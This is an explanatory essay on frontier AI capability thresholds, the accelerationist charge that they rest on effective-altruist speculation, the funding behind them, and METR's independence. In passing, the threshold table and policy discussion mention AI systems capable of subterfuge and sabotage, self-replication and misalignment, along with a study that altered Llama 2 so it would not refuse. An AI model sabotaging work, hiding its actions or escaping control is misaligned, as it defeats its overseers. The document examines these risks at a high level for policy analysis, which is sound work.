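# The accelerationist claim that AI capability thresholds rest on unproven fears

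## What is a capability threshold, and what does it assume?

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer names in advance and at which it promises stronger safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish these thresholds in their safety policies. Some thresholds concern abilities that could help a person do great damage, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Others concern abilities that could let an AI system do damage by itself. Safeguards limit misuse or theft of a model. They include training it to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

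METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed policies of this kind, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies began as voluntary promises, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that have since drawn on them.

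Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that most safety-driven restraint does more harm than it prevents. Accelerationist critics of capability thresholds say the thresholds are based on speculation by effective altruists rather than observed harm. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and some of its donors are major funders of work on AI risk. The criticism is hard to assess as a whole because a single threshold combines several claims about the world, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

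### How a threshold works

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 shows the process from start to finish.

A capability threshold begins with a threat model, an account of who could use an AI system to cause harm, what steps they would take, and which of those steps the AI makes easier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it. The harm must have an identifiable causal path, and tests must exist that closely track the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be immediate or impossible to remedy. And it must be "net new", meaning that it could not have been caused with the tools of 2021, or not at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor.

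This last condition steers the thresholds towards harms with little or no track record. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, saying that safeguards may have to address "harms that have never been realized". The critics are therefore right that many thresholds cover harms nobody has yet suffered, and the developers knew this when they wrote the thresholds.

The developer derives a capability from the threat model. A model can meet OpenAI's top cyber threshold, called Critical, in either of two ways. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement. The other is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

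A developer cannot test a model on real power grids, so it measures performance on substitute tasks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written for Californian and European regulators, describes a set of evaluations with scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, since better tools and prompting may later improve the same model's performance.

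Comparing the results with the threshold is therefore a matter of judgement. OpenAI also considers evidence from outside testers and from experts who try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Developers sometimes switch on safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, which is called precautionary activation. OpenAI says it has done this "even in the absence of direct evidence", and Anthropic did it when it first activated its level 3 safeguards in 2025.

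OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the lower level, High. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what counts as adequate. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber. It tightened security around the model, paused the internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. By September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

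### The wording in force in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI applied version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, to Astra, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a replacement was under way. The table paraphrases both companies' current policies. An AI research threshold concerns AI that can automate or greatly speed up AI research itself. An autonomy threshold concerns AI that could act harmfully for long periods without human direction or control.

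| Threshold | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological (both companies include chemical weapons) | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Upper: replaces scarce world-class experts, so that a well-funded team could develop and deploy a novel weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse. | High: gives people with basic relevant training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle with laboratory equipment and no human. |
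| Cyber | None. | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: as described for Astra. |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. |
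| Autonomy | Systems that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, such that sabotage raising the odds of a later global catastrophe is plausible. | None. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy and self-replication as "Research Categories". |

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. OpenAI has no autonomy threshold, because it considers the threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replication too immature. Its regulatory document does sort models into tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls those tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. The objection that thresholds are speculative therefore applies more strongly to some than to others, and OpenAI roughly concedes this in its own ranking.

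Anthropic's AI research threshold involves doubling the rate of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Anthropic warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input may not yield twice the progress.

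The words "or expects" also matter in that threshold, because they let a company meet it on the basis of future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

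Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as levels at which a model could pose severe risks unless the developer adds mitigations. They cover biological and cyber misuse, among other risks. The company says it starts applying mitigations before a model reaches these levels. Version 3.1 also introduced a further set of levels in certain domains, called Tracked Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025, later updated). An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The same update merged the domains of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind therefore has a single domain where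 Anthropic has separate thresholds for autonomy and AI research.

### What Anthropic's version 3 changed

As GovAI recounts, Anthropic's original policy matched each level of capability with a required set of protections, called an "AI Safety Level". Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it reached a threshold and could not put the protections in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, loosened the link between reaching a threshold and these requirements.

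For each threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrower cases. The first is if it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the AI research threshold. The second is if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

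The practical change for biology is small, since Anthropic says it will keep or improve its level 3 protections. For more advanced capabilities, a written argument has replaced the list of required controls. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that its own threat modelling is sufficient. Readers can dispute such a claim, but it is harder to check than whether a company has installed a particular filter.

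The definitions have also kept changing. Of the four revisions between February and July 2026, three changed the wording of a threshold. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that a threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress level. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A critic may reasonably take this as a sign that the original lines were guesses. Not all the revisions have moved towards more caution. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted its threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own to a "checkpoint" for further testing, having concluded that the ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not call for level 3 safeguards.

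### Inside one biological threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is a good example because its wording is short and the company states the harm it is concerned about, which is more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents. Several steps connect a model's abilities to that harm.

| Link | What the threshold assumes | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The actor | Someone with basic training, and no state behind them, wants to cause mass harm. | Judgement, from the history of terrorism and from intelligence work. |
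| The missing skill | Such people fail largely because they lack expert knowledge and laboratory skill. | Partly experiment: watch where people without AI get stuck. |
| The AI's help | The model explains and troubleshoots much as an expert would in person. | Experiment. |
| The remaining steps | The actor still obtains materials, produces enough of the agent, escapes notice and releases it. | Mostly judgement, though harmless stand-ins can test some laboratory steps. |
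| The harm | An attack kills or injures people on a large scale. | Judgement, from past outbreaks and models of disease. |

Most of the scientific work concerns the second and third links. Part of the missing skill is tacit knowledge, which is practical, hard to write down and usually learned by doing. Whether a chatbot can pass it on is a factual question that researchers can test in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological materials.

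OpenAI defines a "novice" as someone with a basic technical background in the field, whereas novices in uplift studies may have little or no training, so results for one group may not apply to the other. OpenAI also measures help against the tools available in 2021, so a new model could count as dangerous even if it were no more helpful than a rival's model that anyone can already use. That baseline makes sense for judging what AI as a whole has changed, but it is much less useful for judging what one more release would add.

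To see how the links multiply, let *A* be the number of people who try such an attack in a year, *p*₀ their chance of success without AI, *p*₁ their chance with it, and *H* the deaths that a successful attack causes. If the number of attempts stays the same, the AI adds *A* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* expected deaths a year. With invented figures of ten attempts a year, a chance of success that rises from 0.1% to 1%, and 10,000 deaths per success, the answer is 900. With one attempt every ten years, it is 9. A laboratory experiment would give the same result in both cases, because it tests only the part of *p*₁ − *p*₀ that depends on laboratory work. The number of attempts may also not stay the same, since easy access to expert help might tempt more people to try.

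### Four kinds of evidence

Arguments about thresholds draw on very different kinds of evidence. A benchmark score records how well a model does on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Benchmarks are inexpensive and repeatable, but they test the model alone. A model may answer virology questions better than virologists do and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a lab.

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet, by comparing people who have AI access with a control group that does not. This is the most direct test of whether a model's help makes an actor more likely to succeed, but the volunteers are not terrorists and the task has to be safe.

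Observed misuse means that somebody has used an AI system for a harmful purpose, or tried to. It is evidence about the actor, which no laboratory can supply. It may reveal little about uplift, since the person may have failed, or may have learned nothing beyond what a search engine would have offered. Observed harm is damage to which an AI system contributed. Establishing it requires some reason to think the damage would have been smaller without the AI.

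Both sides can mistake one kind of evidence for another. A developer who presents a high benchmark score as proof of danger ignores whether a person could use the model's answers and complete the steps that follow. A critic who takes the absence of attacks as proof that AI gives no uplift makes a similar mistake, because attacks would also be absent if the uplift were real but nobody had yet tried to use it.

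## What do the accelerationist critics claim?

Accelerationist critics seldom write about capability thresholds directly. Most attack effective altruism, the AI safety movement or regulation in general, so the full case against thresholds has to combine arguments from several critics.

In its strongest form, the critics' argument is roughly that the people who set the thresholds belong to one small movement, whose members concluded that AI might be catastrophic well before anyone had built a capable system to examine. They imagined routes to disaster, and developers then wrote tests for the abilities those routes would need. The critics say nobody has shown that a real person could follow one of these routes to the end, and hundreds of millions of people have used the models for years without any of the predicted disasters. They add that nonprofits gain donations from the warnings, while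 the leading companies gain attention and rules that hurt smaller rivals. The critics accept that the people giving the warnings may be sincere, but argue that their guesses should not shape the law or hold back a useful technology.

### Four separate claims

That argument contains four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
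| Origin | The thresholds came from one ideological network. | Who wrote and funded the threat models, and whether people outside the network reached similar conclusions. |
| Evidence | The threat models lack evidence. | Uplift studies, and other experiments on the steps between a model's answer and a disaster. |
| Harm | Nobody has observed harm of the predicted kind. | Records of attacks and accidents, and of what part AI played in them. |
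| Profit | Those who raise the alarm profit from it. | Who gains money, influence or protection from rivals, and whether the gain changes their findings. |

The origin claim and the evidence claim can each be true without the other. Even if a single donor had paid for every biological threat model, an uplift study could still find that novices with AI do far better in a wet lab than novices without it. The origin claim would then be true and the evidence claim false. Conversely, government scientists with no link to effective altruism could write a threat model that no experiment supports.

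The harm claim is the easiest to establish, but it is the least informative for biology because OpenAI deliberately tracks dangers that are "net new". It would be more convincing if many determined people were known to have tried to cause mass harm with capable models and failed.

The origin and profit claims concern people's backgrounds and motives, so neither can show that a threat model is wrong. They matter most where outsiders must take a developer's word, as with precautionary activation, and much less where other researchers can repeat the experiment. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, because a person who sincerely fears a catastrophe is not raising the alarm for money, even if money follows. Critics who make both claims must therefore mean different people or mixed motives.

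### What the best-known critics attacked

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, made the profit claim on October 14, 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into passing strict rules that only it could easily meet. Sacks was objecting to state regulation, and he blamed Anthropic for a "regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. His charge can also apply to thresholds when state laws such as California's SB-53 draw on them. It makes little sense against a purely voluntary threshold, because one company's promise does not bind its competitors.

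The same week as Sacks, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes, according to Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. OpenAI itself publishes thresholds, so criticizing safety advocates does not necessarily mean rejecting thresholds.

In November 2025 Sacks took up the origin claim, blaming American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network of effective altruist billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) recounts in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. ("Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.) He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money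 to a small circle of donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. She puts the total above $1 billion, with Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, by far the largest giver, and concludes that the movement is top-down. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks.

Weiss-Blatt's map is evidence about who pays for research and advocacy, but not about who wrote any developer's thresholds or whether donors influenced where they were set. Sacks went further and argued from the map that the money had manufactured public distrust. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to reveal the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes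 about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. If Adelstein is right, the donors' message explains little of the distrust.

By August 2026 Sacks had left the White House post. In a dispute on X with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he repeated the charge of regulatory capture and attacked the idea of a regulatory agency, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He argued that models would have to wait for "testing and approval" and that the United States would fall behind China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, sided with Amodei and pointed out that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules.

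This is the closest Sacks came to discussing thresholds, which can also make a release depend on test results. But his complaint was about delay and central control, and it would apply even if every threat model were sound. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to support rules that burden frontier developers and spare smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue. Readers can check that answer against the text of each law.

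Two other prominent accelerationists are more loosely connected to the objection. Fortune (2025) named Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI policy, and Sacks among the officials promoting Silicon Valley's "pro-speed, pro-scale ideology". That makes Krishnan an ally of the critics, but it isn't evidence of his view of thresholds.

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic's first safety policy, the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which calls the precautionary principle an enemy. That view would count against precautionary activation, though Andreessen was writing about technology in general. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backs Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes much AI regulation. The Wired article *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* reports that a representative of the committee has accused "dark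 money doomer groups" of spreading misinformation.

### The backlash of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training large models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote in a post that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, an essay critical of the safety movement, Duncan (2026) credits the post with bringing these worries to many people for the first time. Fortune (2026) reported that the post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024. That month, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access inside Anthropic.

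The Trump administration responded within a week. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On September 14 Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026) collected these remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Two days later an account linked to the Pentagon declared that the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*).

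Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Michael made the origin claim, while Trump made a bare version of the evidence claim, and only about machines taking over. His denial applies to thresholds for autonomy and perhaps for AI research. It applies much less to the biological and cyber thresholds, which mainly concern what people could do with the models.

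Commentators outside government went into more detail. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, described "overlapping institutions and fortunes" behind the warnings and compared effective altruists to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. He complained in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) that they want to restrict Americans' access to AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that Coxon had belonged to the movement before joining either company and that the resignation was part of an organised media strategy. Goertzel conceded that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and repeated the report that Coxon left two months before his shares vested. In Coxon's case, Goertzel's account therefore supports the origin claim but weakens the profit claim.

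Critics also targeted METR. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens safety evaluators to what it calls the "censorship industry" in social media moderation. Bass (2026) alleged on X that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success. Because METR first proposed threshold policies, these attacks come closest to the safety frameworks themselves, but they concern who should check a developer's work. None of the statements from this backlash names a capability threshold or argues that a particular one is in the wrong place.

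On October 29, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown, which is again a charge about regulation. The administration, meanwhile, had shown that it was willing to accept some commitments. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. But on September 29, 2026, the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and Vance praised it as a way of working with them instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

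### Johnston's analysis of 10,000 posts

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X. He identified dozens of accounts promoting criticism of AI safety and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", criticism of METR, and the argument that existing liability law can replace regulation.

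Versions of these arguments had long circulated, and each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. They included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

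Johnston, who takes a side in this dispute, calls the criticism a "backlash campaign" and argues that its promoters want AI left unregulated. Eight months earlier, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), he alleged a similar coordinated effort against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. But he grants that many well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

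Johnston's method can show when these accounts became active and what they posted about, but it is much weaker at showing coordination. He searched for the criticism and then looked at who was making it, so his sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all sceptics have industry ties. By his count, Coxon's thread had reached 173 million views, and a thread that size would provoke a burst of replies from opponents whether or not anybody organised them. Industry ties also do not prove payment or instruction.

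Johnston argues that the accusation of a paid influence campaign applies to the accusers as well as their targets. That is a fair reply to the profit claim, since investors in AI companies gain from light regulation just as safety nonprofits gain from public worry. But it does not defend a threshold, because whether a model helps a novice in a wet lab does not depend on who funds the people arguing about it.

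### Critics who want stricter rules

Some people who want tighter control of AI companies agree with parts of the objection. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, is a good example. Its position paper, by Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, comes close to the origin claim: effective altruism and longtermism, they write, have attracted powerful supporters and an outsized share of resources. (Longtermism is the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.)

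They also question the evidence, pointing out that surveys about when human-level AI will arrive collect experts' personal judgements, not frequencies from repeated trials such as coin flips. They argue that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future people, no present harm can outweigh the result.

That second argument has little force against the biological thresholds, because OpenAI's bar for severe harm is thousands of casualties, which doesn't require counting future generations. The point about subjective probabilities does apply to estimates of how many people will attempt a biological attack.

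Müller and Spielkamp disagree with the accelerationists about what to do. They take long-term risks seriously and want "robust guardrails" and assessments of how AI systems affect people's fundamental rights. Sacks thinks fear helps Anthropic by bringing in regulation that its rivals cannot afford, whereas Müller and Spielkamp think talk of distant catastrophe helps AI companies by drawing attention away from harms the companies could be held accountable for now.

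Other critics in autumn 2026 had similar doubts but wanted more oversight. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, mocks spending on far-fetched scenarios and wants the slow, dull kind of regulation that governments applied to drones. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, traces predictions of superintelligence to one set of beliefs and notes that companies use the same predictions to attract investors. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, doubts that effective altruism will restrain AI companies because it is so close to them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also doubts METR's independence, but objects that METR would be too weak an overseer.

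The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge thresholds more directly in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, at the pace people and institutions adopt it, and are sceptical of attempts to put probabilities on AI catastrophe. They also argue that the main defences against misuse, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails, belong outside the model. If they are right, developers may be putting safeguards in the wrong place even when the threat model is sound. This objection differs from all four of the accelerationists' claims. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, for instance through incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

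Some who sympathise with accelerationism see its lack of a policy programme as its main weakness. In *Failing the Future*, an essay from spring 2026, Leicht argues that accelerationists have committed themselves to denying that policy is needed, and so cannot acknowledge the problems or propose their own solutions.

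## Did effective-altruist money shape the thresholds?

The claim about the thresholds' origins is largely true of the first threshold policies. The people who devised them belonged to a small circle that effective-altruist donors supported, and most of the links are public. The implications of those links are harder to settle, because a funder can choose which dangers researchers study without deciding what they find.

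### The people behind the first policies

The idea came from ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center that later became independent as METR. Paul Christiano founded the center, a nonprofit, after leaving OpenAI. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated September 26, 2023, sets out the idea. Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier. Anthropic credited the team with "originating and spearheading" the framework behind that policy.

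Holden Karnofsky had close ties to the largest funder, the group that proposed thresholds and the first company to adopt them. In its statement, METR attributes much of the intellectual content to Christiano and thanks Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, the main charitable vehicle of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and directed its AI strategy. According to METR's profile page *Holden Karnofsky*, he was an unpaid adviser to METR, is married to Anthropic's president, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He no longer has any role at METR, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, where he led the work on version 3 of its policy.

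The statement was written to appeal to people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. If tests found dangerous abilities, developers would stop until their protections caught up, and if the worries proved "overblown", they would continue. It also warned that the science of such testing was very new and might produce constant false alarms. So the policies allowed for the fears to be wrong, at least on paper, but their designers chose which fears to test.

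Their two examples were biological weapons and AI that can copy itself and survive on its own. The second was ARC Evals' research speciality. It was on the list because of the founders' interests, but Anthropic still demoted it to a checkpoint later.

### Who paid whom

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, estimates that the funder had made more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025, including at least $336 million for AI safety. The AI safety grants are a small share of that total, but they make up a very large part of the field's funding.

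The table lists grants to groups whose work bears on thresholds. Most of the amounts come from "Propaganda or Science", a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. The Epoch figure comes from a copy of the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy money | Date | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $1,515,000 | 2022 | Housed ARC Evals, as well as theoretical research |
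| SecureBio | About $1.4 million | By late 2023 | Employed authors of two chatbot experiments on pandemic viruses |
| Jonas Sandbrink | $77,000 | By late 2023 | Wrote an overview of AI and biological misuse |
| Helena | $500,000 | By late 2023 | Issued a statement on AI and biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $4 million | By late 2023 | Publishes on catastrophic risks from AI |
| GovAI | At least $5 million | By late 2023 | Published the policy paper that 1a3orn examined |
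| Epoch | $4,132,488 over two years | February 2025 | Measures trends in machine learning |

Two of the movement's donors also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Both were therefore shareholders more than two years before Anthropic published any thresholds. A shareholder interested only in profit would have had little reason to want the original policy, in which Anthropic promised to pause development in some circumstances. But the shares give both men a stake in how outsiders judge the company.

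### 1a3orn's trail of citations

In an essay, 1a3orn tried to show that the money had produced bad science. 1a3orn checked the citations on biological risk in one policy paper, GovAI's "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models", which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release with downloadable weights.

1a3orn said that good evidence would have to show both that a chatbot supplies information people cannot easily get from the internet or a textbook, and that the lack of this information is a large part of what stops them from making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies elsewhere, for instance in producing enough of the agent, a chatbot can remove at most 0.1% of it.

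Some citations led to statements by AI companies. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours and concluded that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor more than the internet alone would. It published no data that would let outsiders check this. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could re-engineer some harmful compounds, but anyone could look up those compounds online. Sandbrink, whose overview GovAI also cited, called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for careful experiments.

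That left one experiment, "Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology", by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues. Three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and gave some advice on obtaining them. No group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment could not measure uplift. 1a3orn ran a few searches and thought most of the alarming material was easy to find. Several other policy documents cited the same experiment, which made the evidence look broader than it was.

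The criticism applies to thresholds as well as open models. For its biological example, METR's founding statement cites Sandbrink (2023) and Esvelt and colleagues (2023), which are almost certainly the same two papers. So when the first policies appeared, the public evidence for a biological threshold was thin and came largely from people funded by Open Philanthropy.

SecureBio published a second experiment while 1a3orn was writing. People with some training in biology questioned a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, that the researchers had altered so it would not refuse. The participants found several, but not all, of the steps needed to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. This experiment also had no control group.

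One of that paper's authors, speaking personally, replied to the essay and agreed that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The author said the team had discussed including one but decided against it, and conceded that the paper did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts.

The author still maintained that future models would raise it, comparing a good model to a cheap expert rather than a library. It could answer questions a beginner would otherwise take to a senior graduate student, such as how to check that a step in an experiment has worked. The author challenged anyone who expected AI to speed up ordinary biology within ten years to explain why weapons work would be different. 1a3orn replied that a beginner's questions are innocent in themselves, so people could also ask a closed model, and restricting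 open models would achieve little.

Other readers objected that 1a3orn had been unfair to GovAI, whose paper said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to that distinction, but replied that the paper made recommendations for the present while its factual claims were about models that might be far in the future.

I think 1a3orn won the argument about the 2023 evidence. The author in effect conceded the critics' claim about the evidence, but only for that year's models. The remaining claim was a forecast, which can be tested, and researchers have since run uplift studies with control groups.

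The essay's argument about money is weaker. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy had either sincerely paid for research that happened to lack controls or paid for citations to support a conclusion it already held. An employee of one funded organisation wrote that in a year and a half there, they could recall the funder asking for particular work only once, for Karnofsky's project of case studies on standards. 1a3orn also praised a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which argued that developing a weapon is a far greater obstacle than knowing how, and complained that nobody in the movement mentioned it. But Open Philanthropy had funded that institute too, so it had paid for a dissenting argument that the people writing policy papers neglected.

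A study that can only come out one way is weak evidence, whatever the motive behind it. To use invented figures, suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that chatbots do and do not help. If an uncontrolled test would give an alarming result 95% of the time when they help and 90% of the time when they don't, that result should raise the reader's estimate that they help only from 50% to about 51% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)). If a controlled test would give an alarming result 80% of the time when they help and 20% of the time when they don't, the same result should raise the estimate to 80%. The difference comes from the design of the study, which readers can inspect without knowing who paid for it.

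### Does METR depend on Anthropic?

By September 2026 the dispute had moved to METR, which Anthropic's chief executive had just named as a suitable outside evaluator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, was married to one of the lead outside investigators of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic employee had also just left to join METR. METR said it took no money from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended.

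METR's funding statement lists its donors but not how much each gave. The donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers.

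The ban on employees' donations is stricter than METR's earlier practice. In a past fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Barnes, said it was open to gifts from such employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes acknowledged then that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

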